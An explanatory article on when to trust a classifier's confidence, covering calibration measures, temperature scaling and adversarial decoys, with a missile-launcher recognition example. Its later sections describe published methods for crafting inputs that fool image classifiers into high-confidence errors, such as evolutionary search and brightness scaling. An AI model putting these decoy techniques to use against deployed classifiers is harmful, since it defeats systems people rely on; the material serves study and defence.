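# When to trust a classifier's high confidence: calibration, decoys and operating conditions

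## Confidence scores, decoys and the question of trust

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "truck" and "bus" or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Most classifiers now in use also give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which often determines what happens next. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write that a self-driving car should rely on its other sensors for braking when the obstacle detector's confidence is low, and that a hospital should pass low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor. An analyst with too many satellite images to review opens the high-scoring ones first, and some software acts on anything above a threshold without human review.

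Relying on confidence scores works if answers scored at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and anyone with labelled data can check it. A high score can still mislead if the classifier gives high scores too freely, if it is used in conditions its makers never tested, or if someone who knows that high scores get attention designs an input to get one. Armies used similar decoys, such as plywood missile launchers, to fool aerial photographers long before image-recognition software existed. Research on deliberate attacks of this kind is called adversarial machine learning, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), counted more than 11,000 papers on it between 2021 and July 2024.

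### From an image to a score

A neural network receives an image as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as setting negative ones to zero. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, which can be negative or large and has no unit. To set the weights, training software goes through many labelled images and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that raises the score of the correct class.

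A winner-take-all classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe how this rule divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one per class, with no overlaps or gaps. The classifier therefore assigns a class to every input, even an image of random static.

Logits are awkward to read. A last step, the softmax formula, turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. Raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total:

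score of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose a three-class network looks at a picture and outputs logits of 5 for launcher, 2 for truck and 0 for bus.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 5 | 148.41 | 148.41 / 156.80 = 0.947 |
| Truck | 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 156.80 = 0.047 |
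| Bus | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 156.80 = 0.006 |
| Total | | 156.80 | 1.000 |

The answer is "launcher" and the confidence is 0.947, since confidence usually means the largest softmax output.

Subtracting 8 from every logit to get −3, −6 and −8 leaves the scores unchanged, because each exponential shrinks by the same factor and the factor cancels. Only the gaps between logits matter, so a picture with a low logit for every class can get the same 0.947 confidence as one with a high logit for launcher. Doubling the original logits to 10, 4 and 0 keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence to 0.997.

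Positive numbers that sum to 1 look like probabilities, and looking like them is about all that softmax guarantees. Whether a score of 0.947 goes with being right 94.7% of the time is an empirical matter. The test that Guo and colleagues describe is simple: collect 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them should be correct. In symbols, if Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence, perfect calibration means that

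P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

and expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, is the average gap between the two sides. It is easy to miss what the probability P ranges over. It ranges over one particular population of inputs and labels, and the standard methods for repairing calibration assume that test inputs come from the same population as training inputs. Calibration thus belongs to a classifier and a population together. Change the population, and the old figure is a fact about somewhere else.

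### Inputs that somebody chose

An adversary picks inputs deliberately instead of sampling them from the population. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine-learning system err. "Adversarial input" means much the same, whether someone altered an ordinary input or built a new one from scratch. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research institute RAND by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, recounts the best-known case, a 3D-printed turtle with a patterned surface that an image classifier labelled a rifle.

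It matters whether an adversary picks the inputs, because failures can be rare and still be findable. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An adversary who can search for failures needs to find only one.

The turtle is a decoy, an adversarial input that gets a high score for a class it does not belong to. So is a truck with a length of drainpipe on its back that scores 0.95 as a launcher. Evasion has the opposite aim, as when a crew drapes netting over a real launcher until it scores low as one. Zhang and colleagues use military terms for the two, "stealth" for forcing false negatives and "deception" for forcing false positives. They explain that each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and that enough of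 them will exhaust the analysts or lead the other side to ignore its own system. However, they study only stealth, for reasons of time, resources and their sponsor's preference. Carlini and colleagues note that a malware defender, too, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless and not the reverse mistake, but someone hunting launchers has to care about both kinds of error.

Some of the literature uses "evasion" more broadly. NIST uses it for any attack that alters an input to a trained classifier to change its answer, often to a class the attacker chooses. This would include a truck altered to score as a launcher. Using the word only for hiding makes it easier to see which mistake an experiment measured.

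A claim that a classifier "resists decoys" means little unless it specifies which decoys. A threat model does this by stating what the adversary wants, knows and may change. For example, the adversary might want trucks to score as launchers, be able to repaint the trucks and bolt parts onto them, and have never had access to the recogniser. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a security claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, might rewrite the network's weights.

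The most common limit on what the adversary may change is a perturbation budget, the largest alteration that the threat model allows by some stated measure of distance. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the adversary must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance and ε the budget. Under one popular measure, a budget of 8 means that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 256 brightness levels. The assumption is that so small a change cannot turn a truck into anything else, so if the classifier's answer changes, the new answer is wrong. This makes experiments clean but artificial, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They defend it on the grounds that a classifier that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, though one that withstands tiny changes may still fail under realistic ones. The budget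 suits decoys poorly, because a plywood launcher is not a small change to anything and there is no original picture from which to measure the distance.

Attacks also differ in what the adversary knows. A white-box adversary has the whole system, including its weights, while a black-box adversary can at most submit inputs and read the answers. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with five different amounts of knowledge. The white-box attack reduced accuracy to 8%, which is worse than guessing. For the black-box attack, they assumed an adversary who had neither the training data nor the right network design. This adversary trains a stand-in network on other data, uses it to work out the alterations, and then submits the altered images to the original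 network. Accuracy fell to 18%, a loss of 55 points compared with 65 for the white-box attack. They warn that results may differ from case to case, as they deliberately chose a simple model and data set. The figures also don't show how confident the network was in its wrong answers.

A classifier can fail in much the same way without an adversary when it receives an out-of-distribution input. This is an input of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a picture of a bird when every training image shows a vehicle. The difference from the training data can also be subtler. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a US Air Force recogniser was right only about 25% of the time on missiles seen from a new angle, at a stated confidence of 90%.

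### Launchers and trucks

Suppose a recogniser flags missile launchers in overhead images of vehicles. On a test set of labelled images that its makers held back from training, it flags 95% of missile launchers and 1% of ordinary trucks. The test set has five trucks for each launcher.

How often is a flag correct? Say the test set has 1,000 launchers and 5,000 trucks. The recogniser flags 950 of the launchers and 50 of the trucks. That makes 1,000 flags, of which 950 are correct. Per launcher, the same sum is

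0.95 / (0.95 + 5 × 0.01) = 0.95 / 1.00 = 0.95

Suppose the recogniser attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every flag. (Real networks give varying scores, but a single number simplifies the arithmetic.) The flags are then calibrated on this test set in the sense above, because 95% of them really are launchers. The recogniser also flags 95% of the launchers, but that is a separate figure, and the confidence is not supposed to match it. The two figures are equal only because the test set happens to hold five trucks per launcher.

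The invented rates are plausible. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, trained networks to find missile sites, and the separate objects that make up a site, in satellite images of China. Their detector for launch vehicles, tested against missiles and empty launch pads as well as plain ground, found 97.5% of the vehicles and raised a false alarm on about 0.6% of everything else. For whole sites, they report the results of an earlier network, which found 94.1% of the sites and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the other images, with about four other images per site. By the same calculation, the share of correct flags is 0.941 / (0.941 + 4 × 0.012) = 0.95, so this network closely resembles the imaginary recogniser.

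That network then scanned about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China and found all 16 known missile sites there. But it returned about 2,100 candidate locations, built from detections that had scored above 0.9, so fewer than one candidate in a hundred was real. Each candidate is a cluster of overlapping detections, which makes the comparison with 0.95 a loose one, but that does not explain the gap between 95 in a hundred and one in a hundred. A newer network did much better, returning 354 candidates that included the same 16 sites, but still only about one in 22 was real. No decoys were involved, and the area was so large that ordinary countryside was enough to produce these false candidates. Cannaday and colleagues estimate that a detector with 99% accuracy, scanning 10,000 square kilometres in small overlapping tiles, would make 88,000 errors.

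All three numbers in the calculation for the imaginary recogniser can change outside the test set. The 95% will drop if crews start to hide their launchers, or if the pictures are taken from an angle that the training images did not cover. The 1% will rise if someone starts building trucks that look like launchers. The 5 came from whoever put the test set together, not from the recogniser, and would be different for a motorway or an army depot. Someone who reads "launcher, 0.95" on a screen can't see any of this. What must hold outside the test set for that 0.95 to mean the same thing?

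## How confidence is measured and calibrated

Calibration is defined in terms of the probability that an answer with a given confidence score is correct, but Guo and colleagues point out that no finite sample is enough to compute this probability. A network computes its scores to many decimal places, so perhaps only one picture in the whole test set scores exactly 0.9473. That one answer is either right or wrong, which can't show whether answers with that score are right 94.73% of the time. Every practical measure therefore starts by grouping answers with similar scores.

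The definition also has a strong and a weak version, which Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) set out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The strong version covers the scores for every class. If a network outputs 0.947 for launcher, 0.047 for truck and 0.006 for bus, then among all pictures with exactly those scores, 94.7% must be launchers, 4.7% trucks and 0.6% buses. The weak version, top-label calibration, checks only the highest-scoring class, and the usual error figures refer to this version. This matters to someone looking for launchers, because a picture labelled "truck, 0.90" may have a launcher score of 0.09, and top-label calibration does not guarantee that 9% of such pictures contain a launcher.

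### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort test answers into bins by confidence, from 0 to 1, and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, since the answers were right less often than the scores implied. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so researchers often print a histogram of the scores next to it.

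To reduce the diagram to one number, expected calibration error weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the answers and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a second launcher recogniser is less well calibrated than the first and has only two classes, launcher and truck. It has answered "launcher" 100 times, always with a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.70.

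| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | | | ECE = 0.08 |

An analyst who opens only the 0.95 answers sees a gap of 0.10, not 0.08. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.10 here.

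Bins that are too wide can make ECE too low. If 34 of the 40 answers at 0.70 had been right instead of 26, the recogniser would have been right 85% of the time at both confidence levels. It would have been overconfident by 0.10 at 0.95 and underconfident by 0.15 at 0.70, for an ECE of 0.12. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.85, and the ECE would be zero. Nobody would use one bin in practice, but errors in opposite directions also cancel within any bin wide enough to contain both.

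Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because ECE counts chance variation in small samples as error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has ten answers in a bin at 0.9, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.9 by about 0.07 on average. With a thousand answers, the average gap drops below 0.01. The noise is also worse for weaker classifiers, and ten answers at 0.5 give an average gap of about 0.12. Minderer and colleagues found that this noise is enough to reverse a conclusion. When they plotted ECE against the share of wrong answers for one family of image networks, they got a nearly straight line, but the number of bins determined whether it sloped up or down. The same networks could therefore be used to argue that higher accuracy goes with better calibration or with worse.

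Minderer and colleagues chose 100 bins holding equal numbers of answers, while Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. An ECE reported without its binning and sample size is therefore hard to compare with any other.

### The Brier score

A classifier with a perfect ECE can still give confidence scores that don't help distinguish one case from another. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even ones. One forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days when the second forecaster says 50%, but only the first forecaster's predictions help people decide whether to take an umbrella.

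The Brier score, which dates from 1950, separates them. It is the average of (c − a)², where c is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart go through the split of this score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration + refinement

The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, like ECE but with squares in place of absolute values. The refinement part measures how mixed each group is. A group in which the event happens with frequency q contributes q × (1 − q), which is zero when the group is all rain or all dry and largest when it is half and half. A third forecaster who announces 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one has a calibration part of 1/16 and a refinement part of 0. That forecaster fails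 a calibration test, but anyone who notices the pattern can make the forecasts perfect by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%.

The same sum works for the 100 launcher answers, with "the answer is right" as the event.

- Calibration: 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007
- Refinement: 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1675
- Brier score: 0.1745

Only about 4% of the recogniser's Brier score comes from miscalibrated confidence values. Relabelling 0.95 as 0.85 and 0.70 as 0.65 would remove that part. The rest comes from each group mixing launchers with trucks, and reducing it requires a recogniser that tells them apart better. A program that attached 0.77 to all 100 answers, because 77 of them were right, would have an ECE of 0, far better than the recogniser's 0.08. However, its Brier score would be 0.1771, slightly worse than the recogniser's.

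### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Changing the numbers on the groups is nevertheless worth doing, and it is cheap. John Platt proposed the best-known method in 1999. Take a two-class network that produces a single logit z, and replace its score with

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

where a and b are two numbers fitted to data. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a way of calibrating networks, has only one number, T, and works for any number of classes. The procedure goes like this:

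1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the frozen network on a validation set, which is labelled data that played no part in setting the weights, and store the logits.
3. Find the T that makes the total of −log(score of the true class) over the validation set as small as possible, where the scores come from the softmax formula with every logit divided by T.
4. From then on, divide every logit by T before applying softmax.

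The quantity in step 3 is the negative log-likelihood, the loss usually used to train the network. It grows steeply when a classifier is confident and wrong. At a confidence of 0.95, the loss is 0.05 if the answer is right and 3.0 if it is wrong. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains that the search for T is a convex problem, so there is a single lowest point to find. Guo and colleagues say the search takes a fraction of a second.

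A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The picture with logits 5, 2 and 0 scored 0.947 as a launcher. With T = 2, the logits become 2.5, 1 and 0, and the score falls to 0.766. Launcher still has the largest logit, so the classifier gives the same answer, and its accuracy on any test set doesn't change.

On the 100 launcher answers, the best T is about 1.66. It turns 0.95 into 0.855 and 0.70 into 0.625, and ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.013. Platt scaling fits these answers better, and with a = 0.53 and b = 0.17 the new scores are exactly 0.85 and 0.65. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that, for two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0. Fitting b as well therefore can't worsen the fit on the data used for fitting, but it may not help on new data. Another 60 pictures at 0.95 could easily have yielded 48 or 54 right answers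 instead of 51, in which case the closer fit to these 60 would reflect chance.

Guo and colleagues saw this on a large scale when they tried a version of Platt scaling that fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, about 10,000 weights for 100 classes. It raised one network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255, while fitting a single temperature instead lowered it to 0.013.

Temperature scaling gives a classifier no new information, so if a decoy and a real launcher produce the same logits, they still have identical scores after scaling.

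### How well calibrated current models are

The ECE of 0.165 came from a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. It was the most striking case of a general pattern that Guo and colleagues reported in 2017. They found an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 on most of the data sets and networks they tried, while a much less accurate five-layer network of a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. They suggested that once a network gets nearly every training picture right, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores on those pictures closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing so. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss got worse. They did not claim that size caused the overconfidence, but many readers concluded that bigger and more accurate networks are worse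 calibrated.

Four years later that was no longer true as a general rule. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found several recent families both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best designs don't use convolution, the sliding-filter operation that most earlier image networks relied on. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test pictures. The amount of training data seemed to matter little. For one network, training first on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million pictures gave an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), cites a separate large analysis that put the same families among the best on both accuracy and calibration.

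Minderer and colleagues also asked which of two models to prefer when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They assumed a fixed penalty for declining an answer and a larger one for a mistake. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the user declined more than 70% of the answers. However, the models differed widely in accuracy, by 8 percentage points, and by only 0.009 in ECE.

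Many classifiers are now language models, which need no separate classification layer. The user describes the classes in a prompt, and the model replies with a word or letter that stands for one of them. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that reply, so a content filter that answers "unsafe" with probability 0.98 has a confidence of 0.98. Calibration is also measured with ECE, which is considerably higher for these models than for the image classifiers of 2021.

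Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared two ways of adapting such a model to a task. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the correct reply and raises its probability. Reinforcement learning lets the model write out some reasoning, then a reply, and rewards it when the reply is correct. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, on 500 examples per task. The largest gave these results:

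| Training of Qwen3-8B | Common-sense questions: accuracy | ECE | Content moderation: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| Reinforcement learning with a correction | 82.4% | 0.106 | 88.5% | 0.071 |

In the table, the base model was already overconfident and reinforcement learning left it that way, although the abstract by Yaldiz and colleagues describes reinforcement learning as producing "extremely overconfident models". ECE fell slightly because accuracy rose. To find out why the overconfidence remained, the researchers sampled 64 replies to each question from the base models. Between 95% and 99.9% of the replies had a probability above 0.99, whether they were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens the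 better replies among those a model already produces, and the base models produced hardly any with lower confidence.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer. In 92% to 100% of cases the model switched its answer, again with a probability close to 1. So the probability of the final word measures how clearly the reasoning points to a label, not how likely the reasoning is to be right. To correct this, they add a training term that spreads the probability of the final word evenly over the options whenever the answer is wrong. This recovers part of the calibration with little or no loss of accuracy.

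In this comparison, the supervised models answered directly while the others reasoned first, so reasoning may account for much of the difference. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports similar evidence from models that take pictures as well as text. Asking these models to reason first worsened the calibration of the softmax score in most of the settings tested, and in one case raised ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved another measure of confidence, which is how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. The softmax score was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while the agreement count was best in 13 of 16 with reasoning. Measuring agreement takes several runs per picture, which is a drawback when scanning 90,000 square kilometres.

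Yaldiz and colleagues tested one family of models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the figures may not apply to those systems. The figures do show that a confidence score of 0.99 from a language model can be nearly uninformative. If almost every reply scores above 0.99 and a fifth of them are wrong, a threshold at 0.99 filters out almost nothing.

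### What a calibration test cannot detect

Consider a program that ignores the picture and always answers "truck, 0.833". On the first recogniser's test set of 1,000 launchers and 5,000 trucks, it would be right 83.3% of the time, because five in six vehicles are trucks. Its confidence would match its accuracy, so its ECE would be zero, even though it would never identify a launcher. A classifier can always pass a calibration test by stating the base rate, provided the base rate doesn't change.

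The program gets a higher (worse) Brier score than the recogniser. Suppose the event is "this vehicle is a launcher", and the recogniser gives flagged vehicles a launcher score of 0.95 and all others 0.01, which are the true frequencies in the two groups. Its Brier score is 0.016. The program gives every vehicle a launcher score of 0.167, and its Brier score is 0.139. The calibration part of both Brier scores is zero.

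A calibration figure is also an average over everything that received a given score, so it can hide differences between cases. Of the recogniser's 1,000 flags at 0.95, 950 are right, so ECE is zero. That is true even if all 500 flags on open ground are right and only 450 of the 500 near trees are, which would make 0.95 too low on open ground and too high near trees. ECE is also the same whether the 50 wrong flags are ordinary trucks that happened to look odd or are all trucks with a drainpipe on the back.

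In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), a vision-language model answered 13,077 yes-or-no questions about what two speakers have in common. In one condition, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.174 overall, 0.094 on questions whose true answer was yes, and 0.403 on those whose true answer was no. The last two figures aren't calibration in the strict sense, because nobody can sort cases by their true answer before acting on them, but they show where the errors were.

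Training a model for a lower ECE doesn't necessarily tie its confidence to the evidence either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests whether the confidence that vision-language models state in words or numbers responds to the quality of their image descriptions and reasoning. One training method lowered ECE but made confidence less responsive on some benchmarks. Such a model can learn to report roughly how often it is right on each kind of question, which is a finer-grained version of reporting the base rate.

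### Forecasting against an opponent

Statisticians and economists studied calibration long before neural networks, mostly through the example of weather forecasters who announce a chance of rain each day and find out the next day whether it rained. In the theoretical version, an opponent called Nature may choose the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. A classifier whose inputs come from an adversary is in a similar situation.

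Any forecaster that uses a fixed rule to turn past weather into tomorrow's forecast is miscalibrated on some sequence of weather. An adversary who knows the rule and controls the weather can compute each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. It then always rains on days with a forecast of 30% and never on days with a forecast of 80%, and every gap in the reliability diagram is at least 0.5. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves the general result with a less extreme adversary, who makes it rain with probability f(x) when the forecast is x, where f(x) never equals x. The frequency of rain on days with forecast x then settles at f(x), so the forecasts are miscalibrated.

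Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who may randomise, unlike Oakes's forecaster, can bring stated and observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the weather does. Nature may know the forecaster's method but not the outcome of today's draw. Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), proves this by treating the problem as a game in which the forecaster can state only round numbers, say multiples of 1%. If Nature had to commit to a strategy, possibly a random one, and reveal it, the forecaster could calculate the true chance of rain each day, round it, and be calibrated to within the rounding. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in a finite game of pure conflict can secure in advance, on average, whatever that player could have secured by moving second. So some randomised method achieves the same calibration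 without knowing Nature's strategy.

The forecaster in this theorem doesn't need to know anything about the weather. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the result from calibration to practically any test that ends after a finite number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. Someone who knows the test, but nothing about the weather, can produce forecasts that will probably pass it on every possible sequence. Foster and Vohra give an intuition for this in the survey, using a test that lasts one day. If the forecast was 30% and it rained, 30% may still have been the correct probability, so a test that must not fail correct forecasts has to pass nearly everybody. Longer tests use more data, but the minimax argument still applies to them.

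The theorem has limits. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, acknowledge that some tests can't be passed by ignorant forecasters, but these tests rely on what the forecaster would have predicted after events that haven't happened. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving computationally hard problems, such as factoring large numbers. A test that can be gamed in theory may therefore be infeasible to game in practice. The survey also covers tests that compare two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities, and some of these tests correctly identify the informed forecaster.

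A good calibration score is weak evidence of skill, because forecasters with no skill can get one too. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score for this reason. No fixed Brier score counts as good when the difficulty of the task is unknown, so the useful comparison is with a rival or with the base rate on the same inputs. Foster and Hart also show how to improve miscalibrated forecasts as they come in, by replacing each one with the observed frequency on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least its calibration part, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The method requires learning the truth after each forecast, and an analyst who flags a launcher from a satellite picture may never find out.

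A recogniser with frozen weights usually gives the same picture the same score every time, so it is in the same position as Oakes's forecaster. An adversary who finds out which trucks it scores 0.95 as launchers can send only those trucks, and every flag at 0.95 will then be wrong, even if the scores were well calibrated on the test set. A forecaster who learned the truth after each flag could restore calibration by lowering the score towards zero, but the flags would still not help find the launchers.

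## How a decoy obtains a high score

An adversary who wants to send only trucks that score 0.95 as launchers needs such trucks to exist and a way to find them. Neural networks make both conditions easy to meet. A misclassified input can get a high score for several separate reasons, and fixing one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Scores far from the training data

A high softmax score requires a wide gap between logits, and in many networks this gap widens as the input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative sums to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, as described in the first section.

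For any given picture, each unit in such a network is either on, passing its sum along, or off, passing along a zero. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network does nothing but multiply and add, and the logit of class k is

z_k = v_k · x + a_k

Here x is the list of pixel brightnesses, v_k is a list of weights, a_k is a constant, and the dot means "multiply each brightness by its weight and add up the results". Each pattern of on and off has its own weights and constants, so the space of all possible inputs splits into regions with one formula each. A network with a finite number of units has a finite number of regions. The proof then goes as follows:

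1. Take an input x and multiply every brightness by a number α. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line.
2. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is α × (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). The second part stays fixed and the first grows in proportion to α.
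4. The class with the largest v · x pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its score approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same weights in that last region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It does not cover the rare inputs for which two classes tie exactly.

Suppose a recogniser with two classes gives a picture a launcher logit 1.5 above the truck logit. The launcher score is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. If we ignore the constants, multiplying every brightness by four without crossing into another region raises the gap to 6 and the score to 0.998, although the picture contains no more evidence of a launcher. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 3 and lowers the score to 0.95, but multiplying the brightnesses by eight instead of four brings the score back to 0.998.

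Real pictures have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore tested pictures of random noise, looking for the smallest factor α that pushed a network's confidence to 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then reduced every brightness above the maximum to the maximum, to make the pictures valid again. With a factor of 8.1, this leaves about seven in eight brightness values at the maximum. On each of four data sets, at least 98.7% of these pictures still scored above 0.95.

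An older design, the radial basis function network, gives low confidence to inputs far from its training data. It compares an input with stored training examples, and the influence of each example falls to zero with distance. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero and every class gets about the same score, which is 0.5 when there are two classes. Hein and colleagues could not find a comparable guarantee for ordinary neural networks and called finding one an important open problem.

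A change in training helps lower a ReLU network's confidence on decoys. Half of the training pictures are noise, and the training pushes the network towards equal scores for all classes on them. In a stronger version, a search first alters each noise picture to raise the network's confidence as far as it can, and the network trains on the altered picture. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks on different kinds of picture.

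| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other everyday objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.100, so the stronger version works almost perfectly on noise, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on the test pictures. The CIFAR-100 row matters more for decoys, because a plywood launcher in a field is much more like those pictures than like noise. They show objects outside the ten classes but resemble the training pictures in style, and they get the same confidence as before. Even on noise, the retrained network reached 99.9% confidence once α was large enough, at a median α of 45.3.

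The theorem covers ReLU networks with convolution, residual connections and pooling, which were the standard designs for image recognition when Hein and colleagues wrote. It doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most current language models and many image models, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the output is no longer a linear formula in each region. Finding out how confident a transformer becomes far from its training data requires measuring each model.

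### Searching for a high score

An adversary who can read a network's scores can use a program that changes the input, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* without starting from a picture of anything. They attacked two networks: LeNet, which reads handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet collection and gets 42.6% of them wrong.

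The program imitates evolution. For each class, it stores the picture with the highest score so far. At each step it picks one of the stored pictures, changes it at random, and gives it to the network. The new picture replaces the stored one for any class where it scores higher. The program describes pictures in one of two ways. The direct way stores each pixel separately and starts from noise. The indirect way stores a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

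| Network | Description of the picture | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The direct search mostly failed on AlexNet, though it found pictures scoring at least 99% for 45 of the thousand classes. The indirect search reached a median score close to what AlexNet gives real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. On a website where people chose which pictures to develop further, the indirect method had produced images that both people and AlexNet could identify. When the search chose pictures by the network's score instead, people could not tell what most of them were supposed to show.

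However, the pictures shared details with the objects they scored as. The one that scored as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and the one that scored as a remote control had a grid of buttons. Many repeated such a detail, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the score slightly. A high score requires only details that set a class apart from the others, not a whole object. People can pick up on these details if they know what to look for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a machine would give to an adversarial picture, and they did well above chance for most of the pictures. "Unrecognisable" therefore means that nobody would name the object without a hint.

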